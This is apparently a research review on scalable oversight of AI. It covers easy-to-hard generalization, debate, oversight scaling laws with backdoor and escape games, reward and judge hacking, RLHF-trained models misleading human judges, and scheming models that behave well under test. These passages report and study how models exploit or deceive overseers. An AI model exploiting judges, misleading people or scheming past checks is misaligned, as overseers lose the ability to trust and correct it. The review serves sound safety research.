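These results depend heavily on the knowledge premise. Ten third-grade questions cannot teach college physics, so the examples must have drawn out what the model had learned in pretraining, as the researchers say. They also could not rule out that the model had memorised some of the test questions. Their other training methods used only 160 examples, to leave enough hard questions for the test. A high SGR therefore means that training on a few easy labels worked nearly as well as training on a few hard ones, and the model could still have got many of the hard questions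 wrong.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to judge answers and other models to write them. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a judge trained on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. On levels 1 to 3, they trained the judge to mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. It then scored solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5, for which the training supplied no answers.

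They used the judge in two ways. In the first, a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem and voted on the answer, giving more weight to solutions the judge scored highly. It answered 52.5% of 500 test problems correctly. A model of that size trained on the easy levels had reached at most 46.0% with unweighted voting among 256 solutions. The advantage of weighted voting was larger on the harder problems.

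The second use was to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with the judge supplying rewards. It reached 34.0%, slightly above the previous best of 33.0% for a model that had trained on all five levels. The percentages by difficulty are less impressive:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, before reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
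| First dataset, after | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| Second dataset, before | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Second dataset, after | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

Based on the percentages, there were 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. On the second dataset, the model solved 23 more easy problems after reinforcement learning but only three more hard ones. With another training algorithm, practising on hard problems that only the judge could score lowered the model's score on them from 14.9% to 10.7%. The hard problems may have been too difficult for a model of this size, since one trained on correct solutions from all five levels solved only 13.7% of them.

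Sun and colleagues also used scores on a validation set covering all five levels to choose which version of each model to keep. Overseers without answers to the hard problems could not do that.

Voting with the judge is the better evidence for the tasks premise. A long solution can consist of familiar steps, and someone who can check each step can check the whole solution. This may not help when a hard problem needs a kind of step that never occurs in easy ones.

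*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley et al., 2023) fine-tunes eight models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models. Each is trained to answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error if it contains the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68.

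The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The training questions were the easiest quarter, with Alice in the prompt, and the test questions were the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best kind of probe averaged 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on Alice's correct answers to hard questions scored 0.87, so the best kind recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

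A probe might thus recover correct answers from a model's internal representations when the model's stated answers are false and the question is harder than any a person has labelled. But the researchers had fine-tuned each model on correct answers in Alice's prompts, so they knew that it had learned to represent them. They would have no such assurance about a superhuman model.

### Finer measures and unfamiliar data

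Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, thought that earlier studies had relied too much on human ideas of difficulty. They took the published results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and applied item response theory, which exam boards use to compare questions. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and picks the values that best fit the results under this rule:

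chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance on a question that matches its ability, and a 73% chance on one that is a unit easier.

Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the gap widened. At large gaps, the models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam questions in the first sandwiching experiment, models trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups but much worse on those of medium difficulty and above. The chess models had shown the same pattern. Kordi and colleagues conclude that Hase, Sun and their colleagues may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization.

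The experiment has weaknesses. Its largest model had 14 billion parameters, and its smallest training groups had only about 75 questions. On the school science questions, training on one group hardly ever improved scores on another, so that benchmark provides little evidence about the effect of difficulty.

Kordi and colleagues also found that difficulty for models was only weakly related to most measures of difficulty for people. They treat this as a flaw in the earlier studies, because a set of questions that people find easy may include many that models find hard. For oversight, though, difficulty for people is the relevant measure, since it determines which questions people can label. If people can correctly label some questions that models find hard, their labels will cover a wider range than the easiest of the ten groups did. The study is therefore strong evidence that models extend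 a rule poorly to questions much harder for them than the ones they trained on, but weaker evidence that models trained on human labels would face that problem.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak supervisor on ordinary photographs, then had it label damaged ones for a strong model to learn from. They compare the supervisor's position to that of a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. The strong model did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of damage tested. In Burns and colleagues' experiment with undamaged photographs, the strong models had clearly outperformed their supervisors.

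Jeon and colleagues' remedy is to use several weak supervisors. The strong model trains first on cases where they all agree, then gradually learns how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that was. The researchers report improvements of 33% to 57% over the best alternative, depending on the type of task. The method works because some supervisors perform better than others on unfamiliar data. It would not help if they all made the same mistake, because their agreement would make a wrong label look trustworthy.

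No later result contradicts Hase and colleagues' narrower finding that a few easy examples can draw out much of what a pretrained model already knows about harder questions. Their early, broader hope that this would make superhuman models easier to oversee has held up less well, because the benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grows. Their own third-grade test had given a hint of this.

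### Hard questions that somebody can answer

Better results on these tests would not settle whether training on easy cases works for questions no one can answer. Every hard question in the tests has a known answer, so it is hard for some people but not for everyone. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, for which almost no amount of human effort would produce reliable labels.

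In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters for plans to have AI agents do safety research. One task in such research is to judge whether a large body of evidence shows that a new model is safe. Developers could train agents on tasks that are easier to supervise, but they could not score the agents on the real task, so they would have to predict how the training would generalise.

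As an example of how experts can be wrong together, Bowkis and colleagues mention the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light through space. Suppose physicists in 1880 had been able to train a language model. They label only questions that experiments have settled, and then test it on questions that most students get wrong but professors can answer:

| Question | Use | Truth | A careful physicist in 1880 |
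|---|---|---|---|
| Do a coin and a feather fall equally fast in a vacuum? | Training | Yes | Yes |
| Does light travel faster in air than in water? | Hard test | Yes | Yes |
| Does light need a substance to carry it through space? | Real use | No | Yes |

The model could have learned to give the true answer or the answer a careful physicist would reach. Both rules fit every training label and get every test question right. They differ only on the aether, where the physicists have no way to check the answer. If the model answered that the aether doesn't exist, the physicists would probably think it had made a mistake.

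Training only on easy cases is still better than labelling everything. Labels that include human mistakes, as in the painted bridges example, favour a human simulator over a rule that reports the truth. When every label is right, both rules fit the labels equally well, and the outcome depends on which one is easier for the network to learn.

That benefit depends on people knowing which cases they can judge. Physicists in 1880 might well have considered the aether's existence settled and put it in the training set with the wrong label. Overconfident participants in the first sandwiching experiment made the same kind of mistake.

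Mallen and colleagues provide the best evidence that networks tend to learn the true rule. Alice's answers were always correct, so a probe trained on her prompts could learn to detect either the truth or the answer the model was about to give. With Bob in the prompt, the model's answer could differ from the truth. Probes on the network's middle layers still mostly followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false answer.

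To choose a layer, the researchers took the earliest one whose probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as the best probe from any layer. Overseers could apply this rule without knowing the answers to the hard questions. But the researchers proposed it after seeing that middle layers generalised better, which they could see only because they had those answers.

Hase and colleagues' results also fit the view that models learn the true rule. If third-grade examples had taught the model to answer like someone who knows only third-grade science, it should have done badly on college questions. The researchers suspect that easy examples make a model rely on an internal representation of truth that does not depend on difficulty. In a control experiment, they replaced the examples with trivial ones in the same format. The difficulty of the examples still affected the scores, so the model had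 learned more than the format. However, a model that had learned to give the answers an expert would mark as correct would have got the same scores.

In the quirky models, the alternative to the truth was a crude rule that researchers had just trained into the model, such as accepting sums with a wrong first digit. The conclusion careful people would reach is a much stronger alternative, because a model has practised predicting it throughout pretraining on human writing. Canavan and colleagues' results with political leaning are a warning about such alternatives, since adding correct labels from an easier task did not reliably help.

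## From small capability gaps to superhuman ones

The gap premise is that an oversight method that works across a small capability gap will also work across a large one. Burns and colleagues found that a wider gap hurt weak supervision in chess but not on the language tasks. Other researchers have varied the gap while testing other methods, but they have not all defined it the same way, and a result for one kind of gap may not hold for another.

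### Three kinds of gap

Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a patient's wrist is broken, and a hospital manager has to decide who is right. If the manager hasn't seen the X-ray, one of the doctors can point to the crack on it. If the manager has seen it but can't read X-rays, the doctors can explain what a fracture looks like. But the dispute may depend on reasoning that the manager can't follow, however patiently the doctors explain it.

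| Gap | What the overseer lacks | What would close it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | Evidence that the model has | Showing the evidence | Judges who can't see the story they answer questions about |
| Less expertise | Knowledge of a subject | Study, or a good explanation | Non-experts in the sandwiching studies |
| Less general ability | The capacity to work the problem out | Nothing, for that overseer | A small model judging a larger one |

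A superhuman model would probably have several advantages over people. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) expect the long-run gap between models and people to include reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and argue that experiments should not rely on withheld information alone. Withholding information is the easiest way to create a gap, but it resembles the superhuman case least, because a person who sees the missing evidence can use it. A gap in general ability resembles that case most, although people in these experiments can still check the work of both the weak and the strong model.

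### Debate about a hidden story

Researchers have tested debate with all three kinds of gap. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge reads the arguments and chooses. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A judge who would never have found the flaw in an argument may recognise it once an opponent points it out.

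*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the collection that also supplied the timed story questions in the first sandwiching experiment. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for different answers to a question with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. For example, if one debater claimed that the captain left the ship willingly, the other could quote the sentence in which the crew dragged him off. A tool compared every quotation with the text and marked those that matched.

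The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that the researchers assign to it, and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. These are the judges' percentages of correct answers:

| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| Reading the story | 93 | 89 (earlier estimate) |

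Debate brought the human judges close to the level of people who had read the story. The judges were also underconfident, unlike participants in the sandwiching studies. They answered 65% of the questions with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were right. However, Khan and colleagues selected these judges by training 30 people and keeping the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their answers well.

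The most encouraging result for the gap premise came from making the debaters more persuasive. The researchers had each model write several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate.

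These results depend on quotations that a tool can check. Khan and colleagues point out that without the tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge couldn't tell. They also acknowledge that a stronger model may know things that it can't support with a quotation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied human judges under a similar restriction. They had to decide whether claims about COVID-19 were true using only the models' arguments, without access to the scientific articles.

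### Debate when the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge has all the information and lacks only ability. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The ninth task added images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro was used for the debaters, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

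When the researchers withheld the article from the judges, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than answering alone. Letting the judge read the article worked even better than debate. When nothing was withheld, the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, though both were weaker than the debaters without being extremely weak. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the debaters were also Gemini 1.5 Pro, so that result doesn't test oversight across a capability gap.

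Debate had one advantage that matters for training. When a single model argued for an answer it had chosen, judges were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also accepted fewer right ones. More capable debaters again made judges more accurate, but by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

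Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. One model proposes a solution, and a critic of the same strength can agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the table, the solve rates are the percentages of problems each model solves alone. The gain is how much the judge's score improves compared with hearing a proposer without a critic. The score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to classifying right and wrong solutions.

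| Task | Debater → judge | Debater's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |

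The size of the gap in solve rates doesn't explain these results. The first two pairs had nearly identical gaps but very different gains. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it benefited greatly from a critic, presumably because checking a specific objection to a solution is easier than solving the puzzle.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and judges checked far less once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. The researchers caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

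People may find the second of these conditions hard to meet, because Recchia and colleagues' participants often accepted plausible claims they could not assess. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested non-experts on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and the researchers gave neither copy any information that they withheld from the judge. They recruited participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject.

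Participants chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but individual judges were still only slightly better than chance. The far higher scores in Khan and colleagues' experiment suggest that people find it much easier to recognise a decisive quotation than to weigh two plausible arguments about science.

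Model judges gave mixed results. When not assigned a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Replacing human judges with small models could therefore mislead in either direction.

None of these experiments trained debaters to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces human ratings with a model's judgements. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for correct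 answers instead of relying on the judge.

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and training on correct answers. If the gap is instead measured from the judge's own score, as in performance gap recovered (PGR), ordinary feedback would have recovered about 56% and debate about 76%.

More important for the gap premise, accuracy without a critic peaked and then fell, because the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, while accuracy with debate held up. Overseers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it faster, but an extra round of debate could compensate. This is evidence that better methods can offset a wider gap, although only in mathematics and with limits on critique length. Without these limits, the critic won almost every debate by writing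 long critiques.

### Ratings for overseers and the models they oversee

Each of these studies compares a handful of gaps. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to fit a curve that predicts how oversight changes with the gap. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a Houdini, a model that tries to get past it. Fourteen language models played both roles, and each received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The ratings work as they do in chess, where the difference between two players predicts the result:

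Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, 24% when the Houdini is rated 200 points higher, and 9% when it is rated 400 points higher.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' replies. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so its game rating is flat. Above that level, its game rating rises in a straight line. Beyond a second level, more general ability doesn't improve its play, so the rating is flat again, as it would be among perfect players of noughts and crosses.

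They checked this shape on a game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running count and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed all three parts, levelling off once the programs used the winning strategy. For the oversight games, the researchers fitted either the full curve or a simpler version, whichever described the data best without unnecessary complexity.

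The last column of this table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen model is 400 general points above the first Guard. It assumes the best number of intermediate overseers, which are explained below.

| Game | What the Guard must do | How ratings changed with general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find one secret killer | Both roles improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
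| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improved, Houdinis stayed level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | Both roles improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | Guards improved, Houdinis stayed mostly level | 9.4% |

Debate has the best figure, but its 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The figures are also extrapolations to a 400-point gap, which assume that the fitted lines continue. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair in the experiment was more than 274 points apart.

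Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests, and many would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, each side wrote a plan and a third model narrated the outcome, so a Houdini won by describing a successful escape. The researchers prompted models to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive in training might do it differently. The debaters always opposed each other, but capable models might cooperate to mislead the judge. There were no human Guards, so the curves don't show where people would fall.

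### Chains in which each model oversees the next

A Guard that can't oversee a much stronger model might still oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee a model slightly stronger than itself. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and Burns and colleagues' bootstrapping in chess is a related idea. The chain works only if every step works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

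Suppose that a point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Let D be the distance in general ability from the first Guard to the final Houdini, n the number of steps, and A the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The chance of success at each step is then:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D ÷ n − A) ÷ 400))

With a distance of 800 points and an advantage of 400, the results are:

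| Steps | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Extra steps help at first because each gap is smaller, but every step is another chance to fail. Even with tiny gaps, a Guard with this advantage would win only 91% of the time. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best, and in this example it would succeed about 1% of the time.

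A chain can therefore fail even if each part looks reliable. If failures are independent, five steps that each succeed 90% of the time have a 59% chance of all succeeding. For a 95% chance overall, each step would need to succeed about 99% of the time.

Failures in a real chain probably wouldn't be independent. If the same blind spot caused every failure, so that either all five steps worked or none did, the chain would succeed 90% of the time instead of 59%. But a shared blind spot also makes extra checks useless. Two overseers that each miss 10% of problems would both miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if their blind spots were identical.

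Errors can also build up. If each step leaves the next overseer slightly flawed, so that the chance of success falls from 90% to 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%, the whole chain succeeds only 32% of the time. Engels and colleagues simulated single steps and multiplied the results, and they note that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink. Their experiments don't show which is more likely.

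### Abilities that appear only past a threshold

A trend line is a poor guide if something new happens beyond the last data point. In Debate, the Houdinis' ratings stayed level as models improved, which Engels and colleagues consider promising because overseers might remain effective against very persuasive models. But their curve is flat both above its upper threshold and below its lower one. If current models are too weak to use some form of deception, it won't affect their ratings until a model crosses the lower threshold.

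In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard. If the ability to write subtle backdoors appeared only in stronger models, measurements of these 14 models would not predict it.

An overseer may also need a minimum level of ability to use an argument. The weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study got no benefit from debate, even when the debaters had an article it couldn't see. People might fall below that minimum for some superhuman arguments.

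In the blog post *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, the author expects developers to have little trouble shaping the behaviour of AIs below roughly human level but worries about those above it. The author already expected subhuman systems to oversee one another without catastrophe, so seeing them do so is little evidence that they could oversee superhuman ones. Suppose the author had given such success a 95% chance and an optimist 99%. Observing it should shift the odds in the optimist's favour by a factor of only 99 ÷ 95, or about 1.04.

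This is a good argument against taking comfort from the lack of disasters so far. It is weaker against experiments that measure how oversight changes with the gap, because optimists and pessimists can predict different results. If judges kept improving as debaters became much more capable, people who expect oversight to get steadily worse would have a harder time explaining it. Oversight could still fail suddenly near human level. The post doesn't say exactly where that would happen or how a laboratory could detect it beforehand.

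### Whether smaller steps are enough

A natural reply, found in the essay that the post criticises, is that each generation of AIs that people can control could help them control the next, so no one would ever have to oversee a model far more capable than the overseer. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment was a small version of this, using a weaker model as the judge to train a stronger one. They consider it natural for developers to use the previous generation as the judge.

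One commenter on the post defended going in steps by comparing it to proving a difficult theorem through easier lemmas. A narrow AI that proves theorems might help with alignment without being dangerous. The post's author replied that such a system could do some of the mathematics but not the hardest thinking, and that any system capable of the hardest thinking would be dangerous. Another commenter objected that checking research often takes less time than producing it. Elasky and colleagues' results give this objection limited support, since a judge that could solve few puzzles still used a critic well. But those puzzles had definite answers, and a proposal for aligning a superhuman model might not.

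Overseeing models in small capability steps works only if overseers have an advantage over models of equal ability and keep it as models improve. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more from general ability than the Guards did, so the Guards' initial advantage would eventually disappear. Smaller steps won't help if the game favours the model being overseen. Developers might be able to change the game, for example by giving the overseer another round of debate or tools to check claims.

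Each step also has to be reliable, and people have to be able to tell whether it was. While experts or answer keys can still check the results, developers can repeat a step that fails. Once the models exceed every expert, developers lose that check, and their confidence in the next step rests on the record of earlier ones. That record is good evidence if later steps are like earlier ones, but according to the threshold argument they are not.

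Finally, the steps have to be small in the abilities that matter to oversight. A modest increase in a general rating could bring a large increase in the ability to deceive, because the rate at which performance improves with the rating differs from game to game. According to the post, running a trained model costs much less than training it, so developers who had built a human-level system could immediately run many copies, which might together be superhuman. Developers would therefore have to limit how many copies work together, as well as how much more capable each new model is.

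## Strong models that exploit or deceive the overseer

The cooperation premise is that the strong model behaves in the test as it would outside it. Most weak-to-strong experiments could not have disproved this premise, because the overseer finished labelling before the strong model's training began. The strong model never produced work for the overseer to judge, so it could not win approval for bad work.

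Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the overseer approves, so it can find the overseer's blind spots without any intent on the model's part. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up but the work doesn't get better. Something similar would happen if the inspectors who overlook rust under fresh paint decided which building firms get paid. Firms work in different ways, and those whose bridges passed would stay in business. After some years, many bridges would have fresh paint over rust, even if no firm ever meant to hide anything.

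A scheming firm, by contrast, would know about the blind spot, build excellent bridges while the inspectors were deciding how closely to watch it, and cut corners once they stopped checking.

In comments on Cotra's sandwiching proposal, Evan Hubinger distinguished reward hacking from deception by the model. He thought reward hacking was probably manageable because he expected training algorithms to be simple enough that a good overseer could mostly avoid being tricked by them. He thought overseers facing a deceptive model would probably fail.

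### Training that finds the overseer's blind spots

Burns and colleagues left this problem to future work, which includes testing whether a reward model trained on weak labels still works when developers train another model to score highly on it. Their plan for superhuman models assumes either that a little of this training will be enough or that researchers can make the reward model robust to more. As a fallback, they suggest that people could question the strong model, for example about whether some code is safe to run, without training anything against its answers.

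Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how such training affects human judges. They trained seven-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning and asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. For questions about a long story, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 hired judges had three minutes per question to decide which was right. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests.

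The researchers used two rewards for the story questions, one from a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| | Stories, reward from judged arguments | Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
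|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before → after (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. In the first column, the judges did worse than chance. Judges who evaluated programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they had not become lazier. The model's wrong answers came with more convincing arguments, and its faulty programs were harder to read. When the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

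Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute how much this shows about ordinary training. They agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they found two faults in the story experiments that would exaggerate the effect. The training software cut each story to a small fraction of its length, so the trained model usually had no way to find the right answer. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story at all, so they had no way to recognise a right answer.

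Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model. They gave both the trained model and the reward model the full story, and asked the trained model to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the two faults with the newer model, it learned little, although its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the other two versions or the study with human judges.

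*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software often shortens texts in this way, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either.

The reply has some force when applied to superhuman models. In the corrected experiment, the reward model had everything it needed to check an answer, which overseers of a superhuman model would lack. Neither group tested the most relevant combination, in which the trained model has the whole story and the reward model does not. A model trained this way could earn reward by answering correctly or by arguing persuasively, and it is unclear which it would learn. The original result is therefore good evidence that training can teach persuasion when the overseer can't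 recognise a right answer and the model can't find one, but weak evidence about models that can find it.

### What makes an overseer easy to exploit

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with a language model as the judge. The judge saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and it did not change during training. Wang tried twelve pairs of model and judge. These are the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, on 200 problems it had not trained on:

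| Judge | Correct answers, before → after 150 steps (%) | Answers the judge accepted, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |

Someone who saw only the last column would have thought the training worked best with the worst judge. As a control, Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers, and its accuracy stayed at about 33%. The short training may therefore explain why accuracy didn't improve under the best judge, but it doesn't explain the steep falls under the weaker judges.

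Wang asked whether a judge is easy to exploit because it is much less capable than the model it judges or because it is a poor judge. This matters for human oversight because people's ability to judge mathematics would stay roughly the same as models improved, while the gap between people and models would keep growing. If exploitability depends on the judge's own ability, each new generation of models need not be harder to oversee than the last.

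The results lean towards the judge's own ability, rather than its advantage over the model, as the explanation. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong solutions afterwards. In one comparison Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model gave in about 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller advantage. But twelve pairs are too few to separate the two explanations, and eleven of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, the reverse of the superhuman case. The one smaller judge showed no sign of a gap effect, but it came from a different family of models, which makes that result hard to interpret.

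Wang cites Kenton and colleagues for the opposite view, that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. The two sets of results are compatible, because Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge and Wang's experiments hardly cover that condition.

Better judges solve only part of the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated judges, describes models trained on medical questions, with a judge deciding which criteria on a list each answer met. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend under a strong judge. Yet judges working without the list still preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the list must have left out or misdescribed some of what makes an answer good.

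The same review gives some support to Hubinger's view that reward hacking is manageable. Researchers gave judges eight artificial biases, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six hacked runs. Developers could also replace or retrain a judge once they noticed a problem, whereas the judges in Wang's and Kenton's experiments did not change.

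To retrain a judge, developers need examples they know it got wrong, but overseers of a superhuman model would have no correct answers to check the judge's decisions against.

### A model that behaves well because it is being tested

Researchers can study reward hacking in the laboratory because it happens there, but a scheming model might do nothing wrong until it was out of the laboratory. Burns and colleagues deal with this problem by assuming that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals of their own, and so will not start out deceptive. They say this assumption needs testing.

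A scheming model that recognises an experiment can do good work in it to get its developers to adopt a poor method, then exploit the method's weaknesses. *Protocol evaluations* (Fabien Roger, 2024) therefore treats such experiments as a measure of a method's value, provided that the model is not scheming.

The method's overall value also depends on what happens if the model is scheming, and on how likely that is:

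expected value = (chance of no scheming × value if not scheming) + (chance of scheming × value if scheming)

This example uses invented numbers to compare two ways of overseeing an AI that does safety research. Method A is fast and relies on the model's honesty. It is worth 80 points if the model is not scheming and −200 if it is. Method B is slower because people check more of the work and restrict what the model can do. It is worth 60 points if the model is not scheming and −10 if it is. If the chance of scheming is 10%, method A has an expected value of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−200) = 52.

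| Chance of scheming | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 60 |
| 10% | 52 | 53 |
| 20% | 24 | 46 |

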